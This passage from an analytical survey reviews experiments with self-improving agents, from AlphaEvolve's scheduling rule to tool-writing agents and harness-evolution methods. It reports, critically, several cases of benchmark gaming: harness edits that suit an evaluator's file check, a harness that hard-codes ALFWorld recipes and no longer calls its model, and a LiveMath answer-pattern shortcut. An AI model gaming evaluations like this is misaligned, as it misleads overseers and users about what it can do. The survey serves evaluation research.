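Google used AlphaEvolve to reduce this waste. In this system, language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report that the search started from Google's existing rule for assigning jobs to computers and found a more efficient one. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed historical records of jobs and available capacity. The team then tested the winning rule on more recent records that the search had not used.

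The winning rule is short enough to write out. For a given job and computer, let c be the share of the free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of the free memory. The computer's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler favours the computer with the highest score. The first two terms favour computers with plenty of room. The last two add up to at least 2, and reach that minimum only when c and m are equal, so they favour a computer where the job uses up both resources at the same rate.

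Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One computer has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.25 and the score is −2.5. Another has 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The first computer has the higher score, so the job goes there. On the second, the job would leave 2 processors and 72 gigabytes free, and much of that memory could be stranded.

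A bad version of this rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a computer that is too small for it, because the rule only ranks computers that the scheduler has already found capable of running the job. Google's team preferred a formula to a neural network partly because engineers can understand and debug the formula.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Measurements after the release agreed with the simulator, so the evidence is better than simulation alone would provide.

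But Google introduced the rule across its entire fleet. With no data centre still using the old rule, Google has to estimate the gain from earlier records or by simulating the old rule. Either method can be accurate, but outsiders can't check the result because only Google has the data.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a core component of Google's infrastructure and reports further gains, such as a 20% reduction in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. It gives no new figure for the scheduling rule. Google is reporting its own successes, and companies have little reason to announce automatic changes that made things worse, so a collection of such reports can't show how often the approach works.

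### Personal agents that write skills

A personal agent carries out tasks for one user, such as answering messages or managing files. Some of these agents can add to their own skills, which are stored instructions or code for a particular kind of task. Adding skills this way would apply the same loop to a system with only one user and often no developer.

*Capability Evolver* is an add-on for such agents, designed to work with the OpenClaw platform. It scans an agent's memory and history for errors and recurring patterns, picks a matching template from a library of earlier fixes, and writes a prompt that tells a language model what to repair or add. The prompt also lists the add-on's core files as off limits, so that the agent doesn't overwrite the program that guides it.

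According to its instructions, the add-on doesn't edit code automatically. It produces a text, and the platform may then start a second agent that acts on it. A user can ask to review each change, but the default mode is automatic. How much human control remains therefore depends on the platform and the user's settings.

One of its rules shows how hard it is to steer such a loop without measuring results. To stop an agent from attempting the same repair forever, the default setting pushes it towards new features if at least half of the last eight rounds were repairs. But an agent with many real faults would also spend most of its rounds on repairs, and counting rounds doesn't distinguish the two cases.

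The project's documentation describes tests of whether the add-on runs correctly but reports no measurements of whether agents fail less often after using it. Its changelog credits an agent that the add-on had guided with one feature, the detection of frequently used tools. This is an example of a system contributing to its own improvement, but there is no measurement of whether the feature improved later repairs.

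## Experiments with agents that write new tools as they work

Researchers can measure whether new tools help an agent by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the ability to write them. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, an early example of tool writing, a language model writes Python functions for a set of tasks, and the same model or another one then uses them. Voyager, which *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) dates to 2023, stores skills as code in a growing library and retrieves them for later tasks.

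More recent systems differ in what makes them write a tool and how long they keep it. SelfEvolve adds a function when a user asks for something it can't yet do. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that starts with only a command line and writes its own scripts while it works on a software issue. The Yunjue Agent starts with no tools and builds a library as it answers questions (Li, Yang and colleagues, *Yunjue Agent Tech Report*, 2026). EvoSOP combines sequences of actions from past runs into larger tools (Ding, Xie and colleagues, *From Atomic Actions to Standard Operating Procedures*, 2026). *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) presents a prototype that writes new goals for itself as well as code.

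| System | What triggers a new tool | Check before keeping it | Benefit to later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfEvolve | A request that no existing function covers | Two sets of generated tests | New functions can call earlier ones; gain not measured |
| Live-SWE-agent | A reminder after every step | None beyond use in the task | None, since each task starts afresh |
| Yunjue Agent | A gap noticed before or during a task | The tool runs and the agent uses it | Fewer new tools, similar accuracy |
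| EvoSOP | A reusable sequence of actions in past runs | Evaluation, then pruning | More successes in fewer rounds, by its developers' account |
| Robol and Giorgini's prototype | Information the agent can't interpret or use | Trial in the environment | Some reuse, but unreliable inheritance |

### Scripts for a single task

In Live-SWE-agent, a tool is a script that the agent saves and runs from the command line. After each command, the system prompts the agent to review its steps and decide whether a tool would help.

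One script the agent wrote edits files and prints a warning if the text to replace isn't there. The standard command for replacing text, `sed`, gives no such warning, so an agent may assume that it has changed a file when it hasn't. Another script turns MARC files, which hold library catalogue records, into readable text so that the agent could inspect the test cases for one issue.

Xia and colleagues tested the agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human developers checked. They compared it with mini-SWE-agent, the basic agent they built it on.

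| Model | Solved by the basic agent | Solved with tool writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

In a separate experiment on 50 of the 500 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without tool writing, 64% when only its initial instructions told it to write tools, and 76% when it also got a reminder after each step. It wrote about three tools per task with or without the reminder. The reminder may well make its tools more useful, but the 12-point difference is only six tasks, and the total gain of 14 points on this subset is about three times the gain on all 500.

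Tool writing can also lower an agent's success rate. GPT-5-Nano, a small model, solved 44% of the same 50 tasks without tool writing and 14% with it. Xia and colleagues found that this model misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. They conclude that stronger models benefit more. The results on all 500 tasks don't clearly support this, since Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the four models tested, gained no more than GPT-5-Mini, the weakest.

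Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task, and Xia and colleagues leave saving them to future work. Their results therefore can't show whether a tool written for one issue helps with the next. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) includes better performance from reuse among its criteria for calling a coding agent self-evolving. It also warns that a change that an agent keeps may be a mistaken generalisation from a few cases, a risk that Live-SWE-agent avoids by starting afresh.

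### From a user's request to a permanent function

SelfEvolve keeps its functions permanently, so a bad one could affect many later requests. If no stored function fits a request, SelfEvolve writes tests, then the function, then further tests based on the finished code, as in the earlier example of eigenvalues. GPT-4.1 performs every step, with a different prompt for each. It also reads the results of both sets of tests and accepts or rejects the code. After a rejection, it tries again with feedback on what failed, for up to six rounds in total. The system stores an accepted function with a description of how to call it and a prompt for the model on when to call it.

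Fahim and colleagues wrote 11 tasks to test this. Four required a function that worked with an existing program of 577 to 783 lines, such as one that analyses patients' health risks. Three built on a function from an earlier step, and four processed a data set of 50 to 100 records, for example to suggest friends on a social network. The researchers ran each task five times and judged the results with tests they had written.

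SelfEvolve succeeded in 51 of the 55 runs (92.7%). Of three existing systems for generating code, AutoGen succeeded in 17, MetaGPT in 15 and AgentCoder in none. SelfEvolve therefore succeeded three times as often as AutoGen; the 61.8% improvement that Fahim and colleagues report is the difference in percentage points.

The comparison favours SelfEvolve because the other three systems are designed for technical specifications from developers, while these tasks came as users' requests. AgentCoder also cannot analyse an existing codebase, which probably explains some of its failures. A fairer comparison is with SelfEvolve without the first round of testing. That version succeeded in 40 runs and needed an average of 4.7 rounds instead of 2.2. Since the model and tasks were the same, the first round of testing probably helps.

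SelfEvolve beat these three systems on the 11 tasks, doing at least as well as each of them on every one, but 11 tasks are far too few to show how often it would satisfy real users. Running each task five times adds little information about other requests. The four failures were on four different tasks, so SelfEvolve solved every task at least four times out of five. But a system that could handle only 80% of users' requests would still have a 9% chance of handling all 11 in a random sample. These 11 weren't a random sample, since they include only requests that the researchers thought of.

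They also kept the tasks independent and ran no regression tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether new functions break old ones. The tasks that built on earlier functions succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, but no runs were done without the earlier function for comparison, so it's unclear how much it helped. Fahim and Ferrari tested the successor, ReqEvolve, on 72 cases from 18 projects but still call the results initial evidence.

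### A library that starts empty

The Yunjue Agent normally works on questions in parallel, in batches of 16. For each question, one model chooses tools from the library and asks a coding model to write any that are missing. Another model then answers the question and can pause to request another tool. Several questions in a batch may lead to nearly identical web-search tools, so after each batch a language model groups tools with similar functions, and another merges each group into one tool. The system throws away new tools that the agent never used.

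The system gets no feedback on whether its answers are right. Li and colleagues argue that tools can improve without this feedback because a program either succeeds or raises an exception. But checking only for exceptions misses wrong results, as it did with the money-reading function that returned zero for every amount it couldn't parse. The agent's tools ran without an exception in over 99% of calls, but this figure doesn't measure how often their results were correct.

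Accuracy on benchmark questions is better evidence. On 200 questions, the agent with GPT-5 answered 47.5% to 51.5% correctly, depending on the batch size. A version that wrote new Python code for each question and kept no tools answered 40% correctly. Its code failed in 18% of calls, and Li and colleagues suggest that the record of failed attempts then made the model more prone to error.

The paper also describes the most-used tools, which include a web search, a page reader and a calculator, as emerging spontaneously. This is an overstatement, because the prompt for the model that requests new tools gives `web_search` and a tool for evaluating mathematical expressions as examples. The agent still had to write working versions, but it didn't discover the need for them by itself.

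### Whether the library stops growing

The agent produced 97 tools while answering the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions in many subjects. The growth in the number of tools slowed, then picked up again between questions 2,000 and 2,400, when the subjects shifted from mathematics towards the social sciences and other fields. The tool library had therefore levelled off only for the kinds of question the agent had already been given.

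Li and colleagues then gave the library to the agent for four other sets of questions and compared the results with starting from nothing.

| Question set | Number of questions | New tools from an empty start | New tools with the library | Accuracy from an empty start | Accuracy with the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 900 | 34 | 23 | 73.5% | 74.6% |
| FinSearchComp (finance) | 391 | 18 | 8 | 65.0% | 65.4% |
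| xbench-ScienceQA | 100 | 13 | 0 | 76.5% | 80.2% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 16 | 0 | 59.7% | 60.6% |

The library saved the agent from writing many tools again, but it barely changed accuracy. The largest gain, 3.7 points, is about four questions out of 100. The agent seems to have gone through the sets in this order, so tools from the first two may also have contributed to its success on the last two.

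The count of 34 tools is doubtful because elsewhere in the paper Li and colleagues give 16 for the same DeepSearchQA run from an empty start. If 16 is right, the agent wrote more new tools with the library than without it.

They also froze the library at four points during Humanity's Last Exam and tested each version on 200 questions. Accuracy rose sharply from the version frozen 10% of the way through to the one frozen at 40%, and only slightly after that. If those questions had helped shape the library, the experiment shows little about performance on new tasks.

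Li and colleagues monitor the growth of the tool library by dividing the number of tools written so far by the number of tool calls so far. They prove that this ratio tends to zero, but the proof assumes that a finite set of tools is enough for every possible question, which is the point in dispute. The ratio can also tend to zero while the library grows without limit. Suppose each question takes one call and the library has 10 tools after 100 questions, 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million. The ratio then falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%.

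### Tools from habits, and new goals

EvoSOP looks for sequences of actions that are worth reusing, even if nothing has failed. It turns them into "standard operating procedures", which the agent can call like any other tool, and repeatedly builds, merges, evaluates and prunes these procedures. For instance, if a shop's agent looks up the customer, the order and the return deadline before every refund, one tool could do all three lookups.

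Ding and colleagues report that agents with these procedures succeed more often and need far fewer rounds of interaction. The higher success rate is the more important result, since one call that replaces several would be expected to reduce the number of rounds. But a fixed sequence may not suit unusual cases. If someone returns a gift without knowing who ordered it, the combined refund tool fails at its first step and the agent needs the separate actions, so larger tools can't simply replace the small ones.

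Robol and Giorgini go further by letting an agent change its own goals. Their prototype runs in a simulated world based on Deliveroo.js, a delivery game, and is given only a description of that world and a few basic commands. When the agent perceives something it can't use with its current knowledge and goals, a separate module writes new goals, reasoning rules and actions. For example, an agent that sees a parcel could adopt the goal of delivering it and write the code to do so. The agent tries out new behaviours in the game and keeps only those that work.

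The prototype found workable goals, but Robol and Giorgini report problems with stability and with inheritance (carrying useful behaviour over into later versions). The behaviour also became less robust as the game grew more complex. Their three-page paper gives no success rates, so it shows that such an agent can work but not how often. Letting the agent write its own goals also weakens the check on new code. If the agent judges a behaviour by a goal it has just written, a badly chosen goal can make useless behaviour count as a success.

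### What a growing library costs

Choosing a tool gets harder as the library grows. The model that selects tools for the Yunjue Agent receives the name, description and inputs of every tool in the library. At 100 tokens (word fragments) each, 97 tools would add almost 10,000 tokens to the model's input for each selection. Xia and colleagues warn that too many tools can overwhelm and mislead an agent, which is one of their reasons for having an agent write tools only when it needs them.

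There is little evidence on how much this matters. On the 900 DeepSearchQA questions, GPT-5 wrote 75 tools and scored 70.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote at most 34 and scored 73.5%. The models differ in other ways, so the extra tools may not explain the lower score. In the experiment with different batch sizes, the run that created the most tools used the most tokens per call and had the lowest accuracy, but it answered only one fewer of the 200 questions correctly than the next lowest run. Neither comparison measures how often the agent picked the wrong tool.

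*EvoSpatial* (2026), an agent for spatial reasoning, avoids duplicate tools by writing a new helper function only if no existing tool or combination of tools can do the job. It also uses records of past reliability to choose which skills to retrieve, and it can retrieve none if nothing fits.

Merging duplicate tools afterwards is riskier because it replaces tools that already work. If one page reader handles PDF files and another handles Chinese text, a merged version could lose either ability. Li and colleagues' published algorithm adds merged tools to the library without a regression test.

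Deleting tools can also cause problems. Greyling's *Runtime Tool Development for AI Agents* describes a system that limits its library to 500 tools and removes the least recently used ones first. This simple rule could delete a tool for annual tax returns between uses, so the system would have to write it again each year. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other systems that refine, merge and prune their libraries after finishing tasks.

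Stored tools can also stop working when an outside interface changes, and none of these experiments measured how often that happens. In SelfEvolve, any function that calls a broken one can fail too. Kujanpää and colleagues report that the agent in Amazon's warehouse goes back to writing code when a tool fails. That works if the tool raises an error, but not for silent faults such as a switch from percentages to decimals.

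## Experiments with agents that rewrite their harness after failures

An agent can ignore a tool that doesn't suit its task, but a change to its instructions or control code affects everything it does. Zhang and colleagues built Self-Harness to make such changes in small steps and reject any edit that lowers the agent's score.

### One round of Self-Harness

The agent starts with a nearly empty harness: a short prompt, tools for reading and editing files, and a shell for running commands. Each round has six steps:

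1. The agent attempts every task in the search set and the validation set.
2. The system gives each failed run from the search set a signature with three parts: why the evaluator rejected the run, what the agent did wrong, and how that behaviour contributed to the failure.
3. It groups runs whose signatures match in all three parts and ranks the groups by size and by how likely a harness edit is to help.
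4. The same model, running under the current harness, proposes several small edits that differ in substance.
5. The system tests each edited harness on both sets. It accepts an edit if neither score falls and at least one rises.
6. It merges the accepted edits into the next harness.

Suppose two runs fail because a required file is missing. In one, the agent explores the data until it runs out of time. In the other, it writes the file, fails to correct it and then deletes it. The evaluator rejects both runs for the same reason, but the agent's mistakes differ, so they belong in separate groups. Matching the signatures is mechanical, but writing them requires a judgment about what caused each failure, and that judgment is often wrong.

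The model that proposes edits receives a summary of these groups instead of the raw logs, along with the behaviour to preserve and the edits it has already tried. With each edit, it must list the weakness it is targeting, the effect it expects and what the edit might break. It can leave a group alone if the tasks are too hard for it.

The acceptance rule compares totals, so an edit that fixes three tasks and breaks two others will pass. The published algorithm also merges all accepted edits without first testing the combination, although edits that help separately can interfere with each other. The next round measures the merged harness, but only as the baseline for new candidates.

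### Two edits and their results

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent solves on a command line. Zhang and colleagues used 64 of them, leaving out tasks that needed unreliable websites or inputs such as images. They also used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 180 from AppWorld, where an agent works with several simulated apps. These are the validation scores before and after:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
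|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with 21 validation tasks, each attempted twice. If so, the three gains in that column are 9, 6 and 6 more successes out of 42 attempts.

One edit for MiniMax changed the agent's opening instruction, which had been to inspect its workspace and find the smallest place to make a change. The new instruction was to identify the output the task required and create a first version as early as possible. When asked to count the tokens in a data set, the agent had previously explored the data and stopped without writing an answer. With the edited harness, it wrote the answer to a file and read it back to check it.

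One edit to Qwen's harness added a warning that appears after a failed tool call and directs the model to create the missing file immediately. In one run with the original harness, Qwen wrote a script, repeatedly failed to correct it and then deleted it. With the edited harness, it recreated the script, repaired it and left it in place for the evaluator.

Both edits suit a benchmark that checks for a file at the end of a run. On other tasks, a hasty first version could mislead a user who would rather be told that the agent had failed. The Terminal-Bench scores can't show whether these edits help in general or only suit the evaluator.

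### Stronger and specially trained proposers

Self-Harness depends on a model's ability to diagnose its own failures. Meta-Harness, which Yoonho Lee and colleagues introduced in March 2026, gives this job to a separate coding agent, which can be stronger than the model it helps. That agent can read the code, scores and execution traces of all earlier versions before it rewrites the harness.

A stronger proposer can write better code, but Zhang and colleagues object that it may be expensive, may misjudge how the weaker model fails, and may not exist if the model it would help is already among the best. It can also put its own knowledge of a task into the harness, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the weaker model is working any better.

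In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model with 9 billion weights to read a batch of failed runs and write a patch for the harness. The patch can act at four points: at the start of a task, before the agent's model chooses an action, before the action takes effect, and after the result comes back. For example, a patch could block a malformed command before it reaches a database.

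The training starts with about 1,000 examples of successful edits by a stronger model. The model then writes eight patches for each batch of failures, and the agent reruns the whole batch with each patch, including the tasks it had already solved. A patch that runs properly earns the reward

r = average score with the patch − average score without it.

Training makes patches that score above the average of their group of eight more likely. The agent's own weights don't change.

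The trained model's harness patches raised a Qwen3.5-9B agent's average success on three benchmarks (online shopping, simulated household tasks and database work) from 44.3% to 53.6%. When the agent itself had been trained separately, patches still raised the average from 59.2% to 64.2%. Patches from several much larger models without this training produced small or unstable gains, so training seems to improve harness repair.

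Shao and colleagues calculate the reward from the same tasks whose failures the model has just read. A patch that works only on those tasks gets the same reward as one that would also help on new tasks.

### How much of a gain can be luck

The scores in the Self-Harness table are validation scores, not test scores. An edit with no effect has about a one-in-four chance of passing the rule. If ties are ignored, its score on each set is as likely to rise as to fall, so the chance that neither falls is 1/2 × 1/2.

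Ties make a useless edit more likely to pass. If each set has a one-in-five chance of a tie, the probability is

0.6 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32.

The subtraction removes the case in which both sets tie, which the rule rejects.

Slightly harmful edits can also pass. An edit that lowers the true success rate from 50% to 47% would pass about one time in six. This estimate assumes that attempts are independent and that there are 86 for search and 42 for validation, counts that fit the Terminal-Bench results. Self-Harness kept an edit for MiniMax about how to label images correctly, although none of the 64 tasks needs image input. The edit may have prevented a few formatting errors, or it may have passed by luck.

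Choosing the best of several candidates creates a larger bias. In the earlier example, the best of ten equally good candidates looked 12 points better than it was. With eight candidates and the same 40 tasks, the winner's score is too high by about 1.42 standard deviations, or 1.42 × 7.9 = 11 points. Using four times as many tasks would halve this error. Self-Harness keeps every edit that passes, not just the best one, so the 11-point figure doesn't apply to it directly.

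Running the final harness again on the same tasks would remove the luck of individual runs, but the score would still benefit from edits chosen to suit those tasks. Removing both effects requires a test set of tasks that weren't used to choose the edits.

GLM-5's rise on AppWorld, from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 validation tasks, is far too large to be due to luck alone. The Terminal-Bench gains are less certain. MiniMax gained 21 points on the validation set but only 7 on the search set, even though the edits were based on failures there. A real improvement would normally show up at least as clearly on the search set, so luck probably inflated the validation figure.

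### New tasks from the same benchmark

Researchers call this repeated rewriting of a harness "harness evolution". In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. They split the tasks into a search set of 45, a validation set of 10 and a test set of 34.

Their method was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which an agent edits prompts, tools, memory and other parts of a harness after studying execution traces. They switched off the part of AHE that looks for existing harnesses elsewhere, so that any gain would come from the agent's own failures. The test scores hardly moved:

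| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

This is good evidence against a large gain, but not against a moderate one. Each model attempted the 34 tasks twice, for a total of 204 attempts per harness. The difference between two averages over that many attempts can have a standard deviation of nearly 5 points.

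Ten validation tasks are also too few to pick the best version reliably. If five versions were equally good and each tried every task once, the top score would overstate that version's true success rate by about 18 percentage points, purely by chance. The choice was therefore close to random, and a better version may have scored lower.

#### Comparison with more attempts

Wang and colleagues also asked whether harness evolution does better than simply trying each task several times. They gave every method a budget of five attempts per task, this time on all 89 tasks. These are the averages over the same three models:

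| Method | Success without access to the tests | Tasks solved at least once, with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the original harness succeeded about 68% of the time. Without access to the tests, the agent had to judge its own work, and evolving one harness for all tasks did slightly worse than making no changes. With access to the tests, the evolved harness solved 79.0% of tasks at least once in several tries but only 69.7% in a single attempt, so most of the apparent gain came from the extra tries.

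This comparison leaves out two drawbacks of repeated attempts. They take five times as much compute on every future task, while a harness needs to evolve only once. The scores in the right-hand column also rely on the benchmark's own tests to pick out a successful attempt, and users rarely have such tests for their work. Still, the harness's lower compute use would matter only if it improved results on new tasks, and in this experiment it didn't.

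#### Adapting to a single game

Harness revision did much better in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. On the 25 public games, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 out of 100 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise its memory, instructions and tools during play. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. For example, the agents wrote tools that compared successive frames or marked routes.

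Wang and colleagues suggest that these games suit harness revision because they leave more room for improvement and give detailed feedback. But the agent revised its harness for the game it was playing, so the results are evidence that it adapted during a task, not that it would do better on new tasks.

### Shortcuts and extra computation

A rise in the score doesn't show what caused it. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided each gain on the search set into three parts by building two more harnesses for comparison. One is the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for example through repeated attempts. The other is the evolved harness with any shortcuts disabled. The three parts are:

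- overfitting = evolved harness − evolved harness without shortcuts
- extra computation = original harness with more computation − original harness
- remainder = evolved harness without shortcuts − original harness with more computation

The parts add up to the whole gain. An AI agent uses written definitions to look for the shortcuts, and a person reviews what it disables and how it matches the computation. Some shortcuts may go unnoticed or be impossible to remove separately, so the overfitting figure is a lower bound and the remainder is an upper bound on real improvement.

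Meta-Harness raised the success rate of a small Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified by 27.1 percentage points, a gain of 13 tasks out of 48. Three of the 13 disappeared when Ding and colleagues disabled a warning against large patches. The warning's thresholds came from the size of successful patches in the search set. Another three could be gained by giving the original harness more computation. Some of the remaining seven probably came from a useful notice that appears when an edit leaves a file unchanged.

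The study covers 25 combinations of model, benchmark and method. The methods were Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, which edits only an agent's written instructions. In the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain on the search set, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. Averaging the published results by benchmark gives a more varied picture:

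| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (lists of creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall average of 54% therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 combinations, and both have patterns that are easy to exploit.

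#### A harness that stopped using its model

In ALFWorld, the harness for the smallest model grew from 66 lines to 503 and no longer called the model. It contained fixed recipes, such as taking an item to the fridge to cool it, and a table of likely places for each object. It solved every game in the search set and 93.3% of the test games, although the search set lacked some of the task types.

This program might suit someone who only needs to play ALFWorld, but its success isn't evidence that a harness helped the model, and it could fail in a household with other objects or differently worded tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which proposed the changes, may also have been trained on material about the benchmark, in which case much of the program came from that training and not from logged failures.

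#### A shortcut that also works on the test set

LiveMath has a different flaw. Of its 35 search questions, 21 include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option was always the right answer, and all three methods found the pattern. The pattern also held for all 53 test questions with such an option. The evolved harness for the smallest model got all 53 right, but only 22 of the other 71.

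A shortcut may thus raise scores on a test set from the same source as easily as on the search set. Excluding ALFWorld, test gains were smaller than search gains in 13 of 15 combinations, and in four of them the evolved harness did worse on the test set than the original.

In another experiment with Meta-Harness, choosing the version with the best validation score instead of the best search score raised the average test score by about 8 points on both ALFWorld and SWE-bench. It made little difference to the averages on the other two benchmarks and lowered the test score in 6 of the 16 individual cases. A validation set is therefore worth having, but it doesn't reliably prevent overfitting.

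On SWE-bench, much of the gain remains after accounting for overfitting and extra computation. This is more encouraging, but it does not prove that the harness improved. For two models, Ding and colleagues found that neither factor explained any of the gain during search, yet the evolved harness still did worse than the original on the test set.

### Methods with gains on a test set

If overfitting is the problem, restricting what the proposer may write could help. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bans edits that name a particular task, test or piece of code in the search set. It also requires every rule to state when it applies, in terms the agent can judge on an unseen task.

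For example, HarnessCompass may add the principle that the agent should fix a shared function if it passes a wrong value to several others, but not a rule that one function should accept one more format.

The method also prompts the agent to report where the harness hindered it, and discards any reported problem that the execution trace doesn't support. It develops executable parts and written guidance separately, then merges the useful changes. The experiment used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to evolve the harness and the other 450 to test it. The model was GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning.

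| Harness | Search set (50 tasks) | Test set (450 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, ban on task-specific edits only | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| The same, with the agent's reports added | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Complete HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The complete method gained 8.8 points on the test set, or about 40 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences of two or three points between the versions could well be. The same harness, without further changes, also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's test score from 70.2% to 73.6%.

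The search and test tasks come from the same 12 software projects, so this experiment doesn't show whether the harness would help with other kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues report success rates and the number of rounds, but these don't show how much of the gain came from extra computation per task.

SWE-bench Verified also has faulty tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Both harnesses were run on the same tests, so these faults don't by themselves explain the 8.8-point gap. But they make the success rates hard to interpret, and an improver that learns from a faulty test may learn to meet its mistaken requirements.

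#### One harness for five benchmarks

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tried to prevent overfitting by evolving a single harness on a mix of tasks from five benchmarks, including command-line work, banking and software repair. Each of the five rounds used 60 new tasks, 12 from each benchmark. The harness began as a 49-line program, and the model that solved the tasks also edited the harness and could change almost anything in it.

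A new version replaced the old one if it passed basic engineering checks, such as completing a trial run, regardless of its score. These are the average test scores on the five benchmarks, with harnesses written by engineers (Claude Code or Codex) for comparison:

| Model | Original | Evolved | Engineers' harness | Change from the original, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75% | 59.01% | 58.88% | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) |
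| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69% | 60.64% | 59.56% | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18% | 55.12% | 54.33% | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47% | 37.24% | 54.77% | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

Selection can't have inflated these gains, because no score influenced which versions went into use. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had crashed or timed out under the original harness. That harness didn't limit the length of a command's output, so a single long result could exceed what the model could read and end the run. More than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks it had previously answered incorrectly, so its rewritten harness did more than prevent crashes.

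Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five other benchmarks, where the average score rose by 12.47 points. Most of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching through documents, where the score rose from 34% to 90% once the harness shortened long outputs. The average gain on the other four was 1.58 points, which could be due to chance.

GPT-5.6 Luna's decline shows the risk of accepting edits without measuring their effect. To save space, its harness deleted old messages, including customers' requests. Without the requests, the agent kept inspecting its environment. Luna misdiagnosed this as pointless repetition and cut the stored history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. Comparing scores before each release would probably have caught this.

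#### Questions about video and sound

*OmniHarness-RSI* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that answers multiple-choice questions about videos. The proposer has to decide whether a failure involved sight or sound, and whether the agent consulted the wrong specialist model, looked at the wrong moment in the video or misinterpreted what it found. It then edits the corresponding part of the harness. About 40% of the questions were used for search, 10% for validation and 50% for testing.

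Test accuracy rose by 8.86, 8.13 and 6.23 points on three benchmarks. A general-purpose evolution method that started from the same agent gained 0.35, 1.53 and 2.85 points. The harness evolved on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the other two, by 7.67 and 12.10 points.

More computation probably doesn't explain the results, because the evolved harnesses called the planning model less often and processed fewer frames, although they made slightly more tool calls on two benchmarks. A common pattern in the answer choices could still explain the results. Unlike Ding and colleagues, Ma and colleagues didn't disable parts of the harness to look for shortcuts.

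### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less once the methods are separated:

| Method | Test tasks | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|
| AHE, tested by Wang and colleagues | 34 | 0.0 |
| AHE, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 450 | +3.1 |
| HarnessCompass | 450 | +8.8 |
| One harness for five benchmarks | 29 to 100 per benchmark | −9.2 to +5.3 |
| OmniHarness-RSI | About half of each benchmark | +6.2 to +8.9 |

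The results of the two tests of AHE are compatible, since each is uncertain by several points. The larger gains come from HarnessCompass and OmniHarness-RSI, which give the proposer more guidance on what to change. In both studies, a less structured method did much worse on the same test tasks, so the guidance probably explains part of the difference.

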